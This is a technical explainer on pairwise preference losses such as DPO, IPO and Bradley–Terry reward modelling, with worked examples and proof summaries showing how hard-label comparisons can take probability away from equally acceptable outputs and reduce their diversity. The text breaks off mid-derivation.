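# Pairwise ranking losses and the probability of equally acceptable outputs

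## What a ranking loss is and what counts as an acceptable output

A pairwise ranking loss is a training objective that depends on whether a model ranks the better of two outputs above the worse one. Developers of language models use such losses to make a model's outputs closer to what people like. A person or another model chooses between two answers to the same prompt, and training then raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the other. The choice is usually stored as a hard label, which records which answer was chosen but not whether the other was nearly as good or whether both were poor. Many prompts have several good answers, and training on hard labels can lower the probability of answers that nobody objected to, sometimes including the chosen one.

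### Outputs share a fixed stock of probability

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For any one prompt, the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to one, so training can only move probability from some outputs to others. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) points out that if the probability of a preferred answer falls, the probability of other answers must rise, and those others may be undesirable. Below, π(y) is the probability the model gives output y for the prompt at hand.

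### From comparisons to rewards

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure before simplifying it. The procedure begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of high-quality example outputs. The fine-tuned model then writes two answers to each prompt, and human labellers choose between them. The answer they prefer is called the chosen output, and the other is called the rejected output.

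To turn these choices into numbers, developers assume that every output has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of one output beating another depends on the two rewards as follows:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

This is the Bradley–Terry model. Here σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number z into a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give each output a 50 per cent chance of winning, a reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward output a 73 per cent chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95 per cent. Adding ten points to both rewards does not change these probabilities, because the formula uses only the gap. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes that a constant added to the reward of every answer to a prompt also drops out of the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to lists, so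 longer rankings do not determine absolute rewards either.

The convenient assumption that all comparisons reflect one person's preferences can fail. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) simulated two people comparing coffees at different temperatures, one who liked iced coffee and one who liked hot. They pooled the comparisons without recording who made each one, and fitted a model that assumed a single taster. The model favoured lukewarm coffee, which neither person liked.

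Under this assumption, developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict r. Its loss is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is small when the reward model assigns a high probability to the labeller's choice. This is already a ranking loss, but at this stage it trains the reward model rather than the language model.

### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Next comes reinforcement learning. The language model generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of those that score well. Without a brake the language model would drift towards strange outputs on which the reward model is no longer accurate. Developers therefore maximise

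average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference model, which is the language model before preference training, usually straight after SFT. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model π has moved from π_ref. It is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over outputs y sampled from the trained model, and it is zero when the two models agree. The number β (beta) sets the strength of the KL penalty, so a small β allows large changes. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty is also meant to preserve variety and stop the model from collapsing onto single high-reward answers.

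### Direct preference optimization

Reinforcement learning is costly and often unstable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids it with a piece of algebra. The objective above has an exact solution, in which π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β). Rafailov and colleagues turned this equation round to express the reward through the language model itself:

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + a constant that depends only on the prompt

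They then put this expression into the Bradley–Terry model. The constant is hard to compute, but it is the same for both outputs and so cancels. What remains is a loss that needs neither a reward model nor fresh samples:

DPO loss = −log σ( β × [ log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)) ] )

For each output, the formula divides the current probability by the probability under the reference model and takes the logarithm. The result is positive if the output has become more likely and negative if it has become less likely. The formula then subtracts the rejected output's result from the chosen output's and multiplies the difference by β. The function σ turns this product into a predicted chance that the chosen output wins, and −log turns a high predicted chance into a small loss. Training adjusts the language model to reduce the average loss over all recorded pairs.

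At the start of training, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so the predicted chance is 50 per cent and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. How far the model must then move depends heavily on β. To reach a predicted chance of 90 per cent, training must multiply the ratio π(chosen)/π(rejected) by 9 if β is 1. If β is 0.1, the factor is 9 to the tenth power, roughly 3.5 billion. Recent open models such as Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, still use DPO as a training stage (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*).

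### The general form

DPO belongs to a larger family. Razin and colleagues write its members as

loss = ℓ( log π(chosen) − log π(rejected) )

where ℓ is a convex function that slopes downwards at the point where training begins, so that a wider gap means a smaller loss. The reference model has not vanished from DPO in this notation. Its probabilities are fixed, so they merely shift the difference by a constant for each pair, and ℓ can absorb the shift.

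The methods differ in their choice of ℓ, as Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Generalized Preference Optimization*. DPO uses the logistic function, so widening the gap always lowers the loss. With a hinge function, widening the gap beyond a set margin lowers the loss no further. IPO uses a squared function, which penalises gaps both above and below a target. Two slightly earlier methods also use a hinge. SLiC-HF (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) applies it to the difference in log probabilities, and RRHF (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) does the same after dividing each log probability by the length of the output. Both also include an SFT term that directly raises the probability of good example outputs.

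Such a loss depends only on the difference between the chosen and rejected outputs. This difference grows when the chosen output becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, but it also grows when both become less likely, provided that the rejected one falls faster. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about DPO, which only requires the chosen output to become more likely relative to the rejected one.

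### Acceptable outputs

An acceptable output is one that a competent judge would accept as a good answer to the prompt. The judge says yes or no to each output separately, without ranking them, so a prompt may have one acceptable output, thousands or none. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the year of Malaysia's independence. The answer 1957 refers to the Federation of Malaya, and 1963 to the formation of Malaysia with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Both answers are defensible, but a forced choice between them still makes one the winner.

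Their study avoided the forced choice by having twenty Malaysian participants judge three responses per prompt, each on its own, so that they could accept all of them or none. On 85 of 107 prompts, at least two responses had the approval of two of the three people who judged them. The researchers deliberately chose value-laden topics, so the share may well be lower for everyday requests, but losing a comparison would still not mean that an answer is bad.

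Suppose a prompt has only five possible outputs, and the reference model gives them these probabilities: A 0.40, B 0.30, C 0.15, D 0.10 and E 0.05. Outputs A, B and C are acceptable, and D and E are bad. The training data contain one comparison for this prompt, in which A beats D. The acceptable mass, meaning the total probability of the acceptable outputs, is 0.40 + 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.85.

### Three events that are easy to confuse

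A ranking loss can improve while the chosen output becomes less likely. Suppose that A, the chosen output, drops from 0.40 to 0.20 while D drops from 0.10 to 0.01. A was four times as likely as D and is now twenty times as likely, so the loss has improved even though A has lost half its probability. Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement. They call it benign if the freed probability goes to outputs as good as the chosen one (here B and C), and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones (here E). In experiments on four preference datasets, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) found that the winning responses became less likely during training (*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*).

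The probability of a good output that lost a comparison may fall. The example doesn't show this yet, because the losing output, D, was not good. If we add a second comparison, in which A narrowly beats B, then B enters the loss exactly where D did. Training is meant to push B down relative to A. The problem comes from the hard label, which leaves out the fact that B was good.

The probability of a good output may also fall even if that output was never compared. In the original example, the loss has no term for B or C, but their probabilities still change because all five probabilities must add up to one and the same network parameters produce them all. If A's probability rises to 0.88, B and C can have at most 0.12 between them, however good they are.

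Researchers need to measure these events separately, because someone who tracked only the chosen output would see no problem in the case where A rises to 0.88. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) therefore reports the change in probability for chosen responses separately from the change for other responses, which are never training targets.

### Acceptable mass and spread

Spread is how evenly the acceptable mass is divided among the acceptable outputs. Dividing each acceptable output's probability by the acceptable mass gives shares q that add up to one, and the entropy of these shares, −Σ q log q, measures the spread. The exponential of the entropy is the effective number of outputs, which is the number of equally likely outputs that would have the same entropy. For three acceptable outputs, the effective number is 3 if their shares are equal and 1 if one output has all the acceptable mass.

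The table shows the reference model and four possible states of it after training. In all four, A has become more likely relative to D, so the ranking loss is lower than at the start.

| State of the model | A | B | C | D | E | Acceptable mass | Effective number of acceptable outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 2.80 |
| Bad outputs shrink, good ones keep their proportions | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 2.79 |
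| A takes nearly everything | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 1.44 |
| A falls, B and C gain | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 2.78 |
| A falls, E gains | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 2.77 |

The three states with a mass of 0.97 each give an acceptable answer 97 times in 100, so a judge who read one answer per prompt could not tell them apart, even though one has lost half of its variety. In the last row, the spread is almost unchanged, but the model is much worse.

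Variety measured over all outputs, good and bad together, can fall even when the model improves. For example, the effective number falls from 4.02 in the reference model to 3.16 in the state where only the bad outputs lose probability. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, therefore compute the effective number among successful outputs only. They also count solution strategies rather than wordings, so two phrasings of one proof count as one.

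Real models have too many possible outputs to list, so researchers estimate variety from samples. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, draw 16 outputs per prompt and compute a Vendi score, which is an effective number of distinct outputs based on how similar they are in meaning. The score is 1 if all 16 are alike and 16 if they have nothing in common.

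### Why spread matters

For a question with one short correct answer, a loss of spread may do no harm. It is more harmful for creative requests, where a user who asks for ten story ideas wants them to differ. On contested questions, a model with little spread gives every user the same side of the argument, even if other sides are just as defensible.

Spread also matters for search. If a program can check answers automatically, users can sample many and keep one that works. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. When Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested Codex, an early programming model, one sample per problem solved 28.8 per cent of their problems and 100 samples solved 70.2 per cent. To estimate pass@k they drew a larger number n of samples (200 in their case), counted the c correct ones,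 and computed

pass@k = 1 − (number of ways to pick k samples from the n − c wrong ones) / (number of ways to pick k from all n)

averaged over problems. The estimate rests on independent draws from the model, a condition that *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) finds violated when evaluators put the test cases of a single program in the place of separate samples.

On a single problem, pass@k depends only on the total probability p of correct outputs: for independent draws it is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Across several problems, varying the approach can help when the one that will work cannot be predicted. Suppose two problems need different approaches. A model that divides its attempts evenly between the approaches has p = 0.5 on both problems, while a model that always tries the same one has p = 1 on the first and p = 0 on the second. Both models have a pass@1 of 50 per cent, but at ten samples the first reaches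 99.9 per cent and the second is still at 50. The Codex experiments are consistent with this. Raising the sampling temperature makes outputs more varied, and for one mid-sized model the best temperature was 0.2 for a single sample and 0.8 for a hundred.

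## Proofs about the loss: what comparisons leave undetermined

In the five-output example, A, B and C are acceptable, and A beats D in the only comparison. The DPO loss therefore depends only on the ratio of A's probability to D's. The two trained models in this table have the same ratio, so they have the same loss.

| Model | A | B | C | D | E | A/D | DPO loss at β = 0.1 | Acceptable mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
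| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.693 | 0.85 |
| First trained model | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 49 | 0.576 | 0.94 |
| Second trained model | 0.0049 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.0001 | 0.545 | 49 | 0.576 | 0.455 |

In both trained models, the ratio of A's probability to D's has grown by a factor of 12.25, so the loss is the same, −log σ(0.1 × log 12.25) = 0.576. But the first model gives an acceptable answer 94 times in 100, while the second gives the bad output E more than half the time and almost never gives A, the answer the labeller chose. A ratio of 49 means that A has 98 per cent of the combined probability of A and D. It does not determine how large that combined probability is, or how the rest is split among B, C and E.

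The DPO loss can fall while the rejected output remains more likely than the chosen one, because the loss compares the ratio of their probabilities with the same ratio in the reference model. Suppose that a reference model gives the chosen output a probability of 0.01 and the rejected one 0.20, and that training changes these to 0.05 and 0.10. The ratio of chosen to rejected has grown tenfold and the loss has fallen, but the model is still twice as likely to write the rejected output. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that such models exist whenever the reference model favours the rejected output strongly enough. They present this as a difference between DPO and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but concede that the exact optimum of the reinforcement-learning objective can also give the rejected output a higher probability, since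 the penalty keeps it near the reference model.

### Optimal models that almost never give the chosen answer

Fisch and colleagues worked out which models minimise the DPO loss in a simple case. No output appears in more than one pair, each pair has one hard label, and the model has a separate parameter for each output, so it can set every probability freely. They prove (Proposition 1) that, for any β above zero, π(chosen)/π(rejected) is infinitely larger at every global minimum than in the reference model. Raising this ratio always lowers the logistic loss, and raising it for one pair never lowers it for another.

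Their Corollary 1 describes the whole set of optimal models. If the reference model gives every output a probability strictly between 0 and 1, a model is optimal exactly when it gives every rejected output a probability of zero and every chosen output a probability above zero. (Training can only approach this limit, since a network never gives an output a probability of exactly zero.) In the example, D must have zero probability and A must have more than zero, but A's probability may be one in a million while E has all the rest. That model has the same loss as one that divides all its probability evenly among A, B and C. The optimal models therefore include excellent and terrible ones, and the one that training approaches depends on things outside the loss, such as the network and its starting point.

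A larger β strengthens the KL penalty, but according to Fisch and colleagues, it can slow the approach to a degenerate model but cannot prevent it. The table illustrates this. When A/D has grown by a factor of 12.25, the loss is 0.576 if β is 0.1 and 0.078 if β is 1. With the larger β, the loss has little room left to fall, so training pushes more weakly from then on, but increasing A/D further would still lower the loss.

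The paper argues that these assumptions are close to practice. A typical dataset has one label per pair, or at most a few, and the model has billions of parameters, far more than there are comparisons. Overlapping pairs don't protect good outputs. Suppose that A narrowly beats B, and B beats D, each with a single hard label. The loss then approaches its minimum as the probability ratios B/A and D/B both go to zero. B's probability therefore goes to zero, although B is a good answer and won one of its two comparisons.

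To see how training could reach a bad optimum, Fisch and colleagues analysed a bag-of-words model, which draws each word independently and ignores order. Such a model might have a vocabulary of five words, all equally likely at first. Suppose the chosen output is "the soup is hot" and the rejected one is "the soup is cold". The three shared words cancel out of the ratio of the two outputs' probabilities, so training adjusts only the parameters of "hot" and "cold". But the probability that "hot" gains comes partly from "the", "soup" and "is", which are also in the chosen output. By the time the chosen output is 403 times as likely as the rejected one, its probability has fallen from 0.0016 to 0.00007, and "hot hot hot hot" has a probability of 0.57.

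The paper proves this in general for one pair of equally long outputs. Probability moves from the chosen output to a string that repeats a single word, the one whose count in the chosen output most exceeds its count in the rejected output. This happens faster when the two outputs are alike. The proof shows that an upper bound on the chosen output's probability declines, so the probability itself may rise for a while. In the soup example, it rises to about 0.0022 before it falls. A real language model can make "hot" more likely after "the soup is" without making it more likely everywhere, so the result shows that the loss allows such a collapse, not that it must happen in large models.

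### One equation for two probabilities

Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, trace the same problem to a missing equation. They treat DPO as a classifier that predicts which output won, and they replace the hard label by a soft one, which states that the chosen output wins with probability 1 − ε. The loss is then as small as it can be when

π(chosen) = η × π(rejected), where η = ((1 − ε)/ε)^(1/β) × π_ref(chosen)/π_ref(rejected)

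This is one equation for two unknown probabilities. In the paper's example, ε is 1/11, β is 1, and the reference model gives the chosen output 0.02 and the rejected one 0.01, so η is 20. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 satisfy the equation and make both outputs likelier than under the reference model, but so do 0.001 and 0.00005, which make both much less likely. (The paper prints 0.0002 instead of 0.00005, but that would make the ratio 5.) The two probabilities cannot sum to more than one, which limits how far they can rise together, but both can fall arbitrarily close to zero.

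With soft labels, the target is no longer certainty, so the best ratio is finite and the rejected output keeps some probability. Asadi and colleagues show that IPO, which uses a squared loss, amounts to using soft labels with a target of σ(1/2), or 62 per cent. But IPO also gives only one equation per pair, so it doesn't determine the level of the two probabilities either. The method Asadi and colleagues propose adds a constraint that stops both probabilities from moving in the same direction.

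Even that constraint does not directly restrict outputs outside the pair. A model of five outputs has four free probabilities, since the fifth follows from the sum. One comparison determines one of them and a constraint on the pair determines another, which leaves open how the remaining probability is divided among B, C and E. A real prompt has an astronomical number of possible answers, so nearly all of their probabilities are left undetermined.

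### When the model cannot fit every comparison

So far, the model could assign any probability to each output. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible outputs, so changing one output's probability changes others too. This removes some of the freedom but creates a different problem. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that when no setting of the parameters reproduces the raters' true rewards, DPO finds the closest reward function that the model can express. Closeness is measured by the KL divergence between the true and predicted chances of winning, summed over all pairs and weighted by how often raters compared each pair. The trained model therefore depends on how the pairs were chosen as well as on what people prefer.

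Their example has three outputs, here called P, Q and R, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model has a single parameter θ, and the probabilities of P, Q and R are proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1, so P can become more likely only if Q becomes less likely. At the start, θ is 0 and all three are equally likely. Raters prefer P to R 73 per cent of the time. If nearly all comparisons are between P and R, training raises θ to match that figure, which makes Q, the best output, less likely. With β at 10, Q's probability falls from 33.3 to about 30.1 per cent and the average reward drops from 2.00 to 1.97. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, θ falls below 0 and Q becomes more likely.

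The labels in this example follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and their number is unlimited. Gopalan and colleagues point out that two-stage reinforcement learning, with a separate reward model, could not have lowered the average reward below that of the reference model. Their analysis covers large values of β, which keep the model close to where it began, so it does not show how large the drop in reward is at the small values common in practice.

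### Two equally good outputs

Suppose next that A and B are equally good and equally likely under the reference model, and that several raters compare them without being allowed to call a tie. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, restate a standard result about the logistic loss: it is smallest when the predicted log-odds equal the log-odds of the preferences. In DPO the predicted log-odds are β log(π(A)/π(B)) when the reference probabilities are equal. It follows that

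π(A)/π(B) = (votes for A / votes for B)^(1/β)

The model reproduces the vote if β is 1 and raises the odds to the tenth power if β is 0.1. The table shows the result for five raters and the chance of each split if every rater tosses a fair coin.

| Vote | Chance with fair coins | Fitted ratio at β = 1 | Fitted ratio at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 62.5% | 1.5 to 1 | about 58 to 1 |
| 4–1 | 31.25% | 4 to 1 | about 1,050,000 to 1 |
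| 5–0 | 6.25% | no finite optimum | no finite optimum |

Five raters can never tie, so one of two equally good outputs must win. The most common result is a 3–2 split, the narrowest possible, and at β = 0.1 even this reduces the effective number of outputs from 2 to 1.09. Adding raters narrows the typical margin, but the ratio of votes is still raised to the tenth power. Even a 51–49 vote among a hundred people gives the two outputs probabilities of about 60 and 40 per cent.

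*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) examines the special case of a unanimous vote. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an output can be certain to win only if its reward is infinitely higher. No finite KL penalty can outweigh an infinite difference in reward, so the optimal model gives the losing output a probability of zero at any β. The penalty has less effect as preferences approach certainty, and a small sample can easily make them look certain when they aren't. If 80 per cent of people prefer A, five raters will all choose A about a third of the time, and with only one rater the vote is always unanimous.

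If a dataset records only the majority's choice, a 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote get the same hard label, and the loss treats both as unanimous. Real raters do not choose at random, and how often they split has to be measured.

Sharing parameters across prompts reduces these effects. Suppose raters choose at random between equally good outputs on thousands of prompts. No feature of the outputs predicts the winner, so if the network cannot memorise the individual results, its fitted log-odds stay near zero and both outputs keep their probability. Sharing parameters helps less in a very large network, which can memorise many labels, and it does not help if the raters share a slight bias. If they pick the longer of two equally good answers 60 per cent of the time on every prompt, the network can learn this as a general rule. The optimum at β = 0.1 is then 58 to 1 in favour of the longer answer, the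 same as after a 3–2 vote.

A separate reward model gives some further protection. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that reward models underfit hard labels in practice because regularisation keeps their rewards finite where an exact fit would require infinite ones. The KL penalty therefore remains effective in the reinforcement-learning stage. DPO loses this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model. Fisch and colleagues restore it by training the language model to match the finite reward gaps of a separate reward model.

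### Preference collapse and preference matching

If equally good outputs should be equally likely, one natural target is a model whose probabilities match the vote shares. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) studied this target and how standard training misses it in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They begin with two responses, the first preferred by 51 per cent of people and the second by 49 per cent. A perfect reward model gives the first a slightly higher reward, so a language model that only maximises reward always produces that response. They call it preference collapse when training virtually disregards a minority's preferences.

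They define a preference-matching model as one in which π(y) is exp(r(y)) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all outputs. With the 51–49 rewards, such a model gives the two responses 51 and 49 per cent. The authors then asked which term R(π), added to the reward, makes this model the optimum. For outputs with probabilities π₁, π₂ and so on, training maximises the sum of πᵢ × (rᵢ + R(πᵢ)). At the maximum, the quantity rᵢ + R(πᵢ) + πᵢR′(πᵢ) must be the same for every output. Matching also requires rᵢ to equal log πᵢ plus a constant. Putting the two conditions together gives a differential equation, and its only solutions are

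R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π

The two constants do not affect the optimum, and the average of −log π is the entropy. So a model matches preferences exactly when training maximises reward plus entropy, with a weight of one on the entropy.

The usual KL penalty does not have this form. Its optimum is proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β), which matches the preferences only if β is 1 and the reference model gives every output the same probability, which no real reference model does. If the reference model makes one response 99 times as likely as another and the reward model rates them equally, the optimum keeps the 99-to-1 ratio. Xiao and colleagues show that replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence does not remove this bias.

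They looked for such imbalances in two open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. For each prompt, they drew two responses at random and computed the first one's share of their combined probability. Under the reference model, the shares clustered near 0 and 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. This is weaker evidence of ignored opinions than it may seem, because a text's probability shrinks with every added token. Two texts of different lengths will usually have very unequal probabilities even if they express the same view. The paper names length as a possible cause.

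Exact matching can also give bad outputs most of the probability when there are many of them. Suppose one good answer beats each of a thousand bad ones 99 per cent of the time. Matching gives each bad answer 1/99 of the good one's probability, so the bad answers together get 91 per cent of the total. Something similar happened when OPT-1.3B was trained with the matching term. The model wrote unnatural text, with a perplexity of about 2,344, compared with about 7 for standard training. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between at each step.) The paper's suggested explanation is that the reward model is unreliable on meaningless strings, which make up nearly all possible outputs.

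They therefore restricted the matching term to responses that the reference model finds reasonably likely, and kept the KL penalty for all others. With β at 1, the average divergence between the language model's pairwise shares and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The Llama model's answers grew from 108 to 254 tokens, and its perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64. Its measured entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, so by their own measure, the closer pairwise match did not make the model's outputs more varied in this trial.

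### When comparisons do fix every probability

Comparisons can in principle determine a whole distribution. Dumoulin and colleagues treat learning from them as density estimation, the reconstruction of a probability distribution from samples. They assume that a rater has an implicit distribution p* over outputs and chooses between them according to the Bradley–Terry model, with log p* as the reward. Their Theorem 1 states that if every pair of outputs has some chance of being compared, the reward function that minimises the expected loss recovers p* up to a constant factor. An output that is only slightly less likely to be chosen than another therefore scores nearly as high.

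Comparisons can determine all the probabilities without covering every pair, as long as they link all the outputs together. Suppose a large number of raters vote on four pairs from the same five outputs. A beats B by 4 to 3, B beats C by 2 to 1, C beats D by 3 to 2, and D beats E by 2 to 1. Multiplying along the chain gives A : B : C : D : E = 8 : 6 : 3 : 2 : 1. Since the probabilities must add up to one, they are 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05.

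Dumoulin and colleagues confirmed the theorem in a simulation. They gave a synthetic rater an implicit distribution with two separate peaks over the numbers from −10 to 10, and had it compare 32,768 random pairs. A small network trained on these comparisons recovered both peaks. A ranking loss therefore does not inherently force a model to concentrate its probability on one output.

A model trained with DPO may not follow p* even when the comparisons determine it. The same paper shows that, for such a rater, the optimum of DPO is proportional to π_ref × p*^(1/β). With a uniform reference model and β = 1, this is p* itself. With the same reference model and β = 0.1, the ratio of A to B in the chain above grows from 8 : 6 to about 18 : 1. The comparisons still determine every probability in p*, so the loss of spread comes from β.

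The theorem assumes that raters' choices follow a single scale, and real preferences may not. If A beats B 60 per cent of the time and B beats C 60 per cent of the time, the Bradley–Terry model requires A to beat C 69 per cent of the time, because the odds multiply. Circular preferences violate this rule, but so does a group that prefers A to C only 60 per cent of the time, even though its ranking is consistent. Wills and colleagues measure such violations by adding the log-odds around each triangle of outputs. The sum is zero for every triangle exactly when Bradley–Terry scores exist. They prove that the resulting error does not shrink as the network grows.

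Pooling the choices of different raters causes such violations. In the coffee simulation, it produced a lukewarm compromise, and Dumoulin and colleagues found the same with a small language model. One synthetic rater liked short sentences, another liked long ones, and the model trained on their pooled choices often wrote medium-length sentences. When a single rater liked both short and long sentences, the model learned to write both.

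But even if every rater followed the rule perfectly, the recovery theorem would not apply to ordinary preference data, because the data does not meet its coverage assumption. The theorem concerns the expected loss over all pairs that could be compared, with the correct vote share for each. In principle that includes any pair of outputs, because a language model gives every string some probability. But an actual dataset has only one or a few pairs for each prompt, often with one hard label per pair, so the comparisons do not link the prompt's possible outputs together and the recorded vote shares are 0 or 1. Under these conditions, the result by Fisch and colleagues applies, and the loss has the many optima described above.

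In practice, the network links the outputs. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) define a measure of connectivity that accounts for this. If every output has its own score, connectivity depends only on which outputs raters compared, and it is zero when the comparisons fall into unconnected groups. If scores depend on shared features, such as politeness or length, a comparison on one prompt also gives information about other prompts, and connectivity can be above zero even when no output appears twice.

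The paper computes this measure for four public preference datasets. It also trains a simple reward model on 10,000 pairs from each and tests how well each model orders pairs from one of the four, UltraFeedback. The two safety-focused datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, had the lowest connectivity to the test pairs, and their models were right 74 and 75 per cent of the time. SHP had the highest connectivity, and its model was right 78 per cent of the time. The model trained on UltraFeedback itself was right 82 per cent of the time, with lower connectivity than SHP but wider gaps between rewards.

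These reward models had never seen the test pairs, so shared features do supply much of what the comparisons lack. But the test measures only whether a reward model scores the better of two outputs higher. A language model's probabilities depend on the size of the reward gap, and at β = 0.1 an error of 0.4 in the gap changes the ratio between two outputs' probabilities by a factor of about 55. Close pairs are also the hardest to learn. In simulations with known scores, Pukdee and colleagues found that widening the gaps between scores improved accuracy most on the pairs that originally had the closest scores.

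## Proofs about training steps: how good outputs lose probability

The same ranking loss has both excellent and terrible optima, and which one a model approaches depends on how gradient descent changes the model at each step. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter, then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Most parameters affect many outputs, so a step that widens the gap between A and D can also change the probabilities of B, C and E.

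A language model gives every candidate token a score z (also called a logit) and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

π(k) = exp(z_k) / [sum of exp(z_j) over all candidates j]

All candidates share the same denominator, which cancels in the ratio of two probabilities, so log(π(A)/π(D)) = z_A − z_D. A DPO step therefore raises the score of the chosen output and lowers the score of the rejected output by the same amount, η. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) derives η as the learning rate times β(1 − a), where a is the model's current predicted chance that the chosen output wins. Most of the proofs below concern single-token outputs, because one softmax then covers all possible outputs.

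### When every output has its own score

In the simplest case, training adjusts the score of each output separately. In the five-output example, where A beats D, a step with η = 1 raises A's score by 1, which multiplies exp(z_A) by 2.718. It also lowers D's score by 1, which divides exp(z_D) by the same number. The scores of B, C and E don't change.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
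| Before the step | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 1.000 |
| After changing the scores of A and D | 1.087 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.037 | 0.050 | 1.624 |
| After dividing by the new sum | 0.669 | 0.185 | 0.092 | 0.023 | 0.031 | 1.000 |

B and C each lose 38 per cent of their probability, although neither was compared with another output. E loses the same 38 per cent because the step gives no information about which of the three is bad. The total probability of acceptable outputs still rises from 0.85 to 0.947, because A is good and gains a lot of probability. The effective number of acceptable outputs falls from 2.80 to 2.21.

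For a small step, the log probability of every output outside the pair changes by about

−η × (π(chosen) − π(rejected))

The chosen output adds η × π(chosen) to the denominator, and the rejected output removes η × π(rejected) from it. At the start of the step above, B and C therefore lose log probability at a rate of 0.3. The rate increases as A becomes more likely, and they lose 0.485 in total. If the rejected output is more likely than the chosen one, the uncompared outputs gain probability instead. When B beats A, for example, C, D and E become more likely until B is as likely as A, and then become less likely.

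A good output that narrowly loses a comparison drops much further in probability than one that nobody compared. If A narrowly beats B and η is again 1, B drops from 0.30 to 0.074, while the bad output D drops only from 0.10 to 0.067.

The chosen output cannot lose probability in this setting. For a small step, its log probability changes by η × (1 − π(chosen) + π(rejected)), which is never negative. Razin and colleagues prove a version of this for single-token outputs (Proposition 3). If training changes only the network's last layer and uses one comparison, the chosen token's probability never decreases during training.

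This result contradicts a broader argument from earlier work, described in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), that DPO inevitably makes chosen outputs less likely. The argument relies on the average of log(π/π_ref) over outputs sampled from the reference model, which equals minus a KL divergence and so cannot be positive. But that average covers all the reference model's outputs, and the chosen outputs are only those that won their comparisons. In the step above, the average is −0.18, and the probability of A still rises from 0.40 to 0.67.

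If training continues, the scores of A and D keep moving apart, because widening the gap always lowers the logistic loss, and A's probability approaches 1. When the predicted chance that A beats D reaches 90 per cent, B has a probability of 0.17 if β is 1. If β is 0.1, A has a probability of 99.998 per cent and B has about one chance in 79,000. Fisch and colleagues described many optima, and gradient descent on independent scores moves towards the one in which A has all the probability.

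### When outputs share a representation

A real network computes every token's score from the same list of numbers h, called the hidden state, which it produces from the prompt. Each token k has an output vector W_k of the same length as h, and its score is the dot product W_k · h, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Any change to h changes the scores of all tokens together, so the scores cannot be adjusted separately.

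Suppose that training moves h and leaves the output vectors alone. The score gap between the chosen and rejected tokens is (W_chosen − W_rejected) · h, so the steepest way to widen it is to move h in the direction W_chosen − W_rejected. The score of any token k then changes by

η × W_k · (W_chosen − W_rejected)

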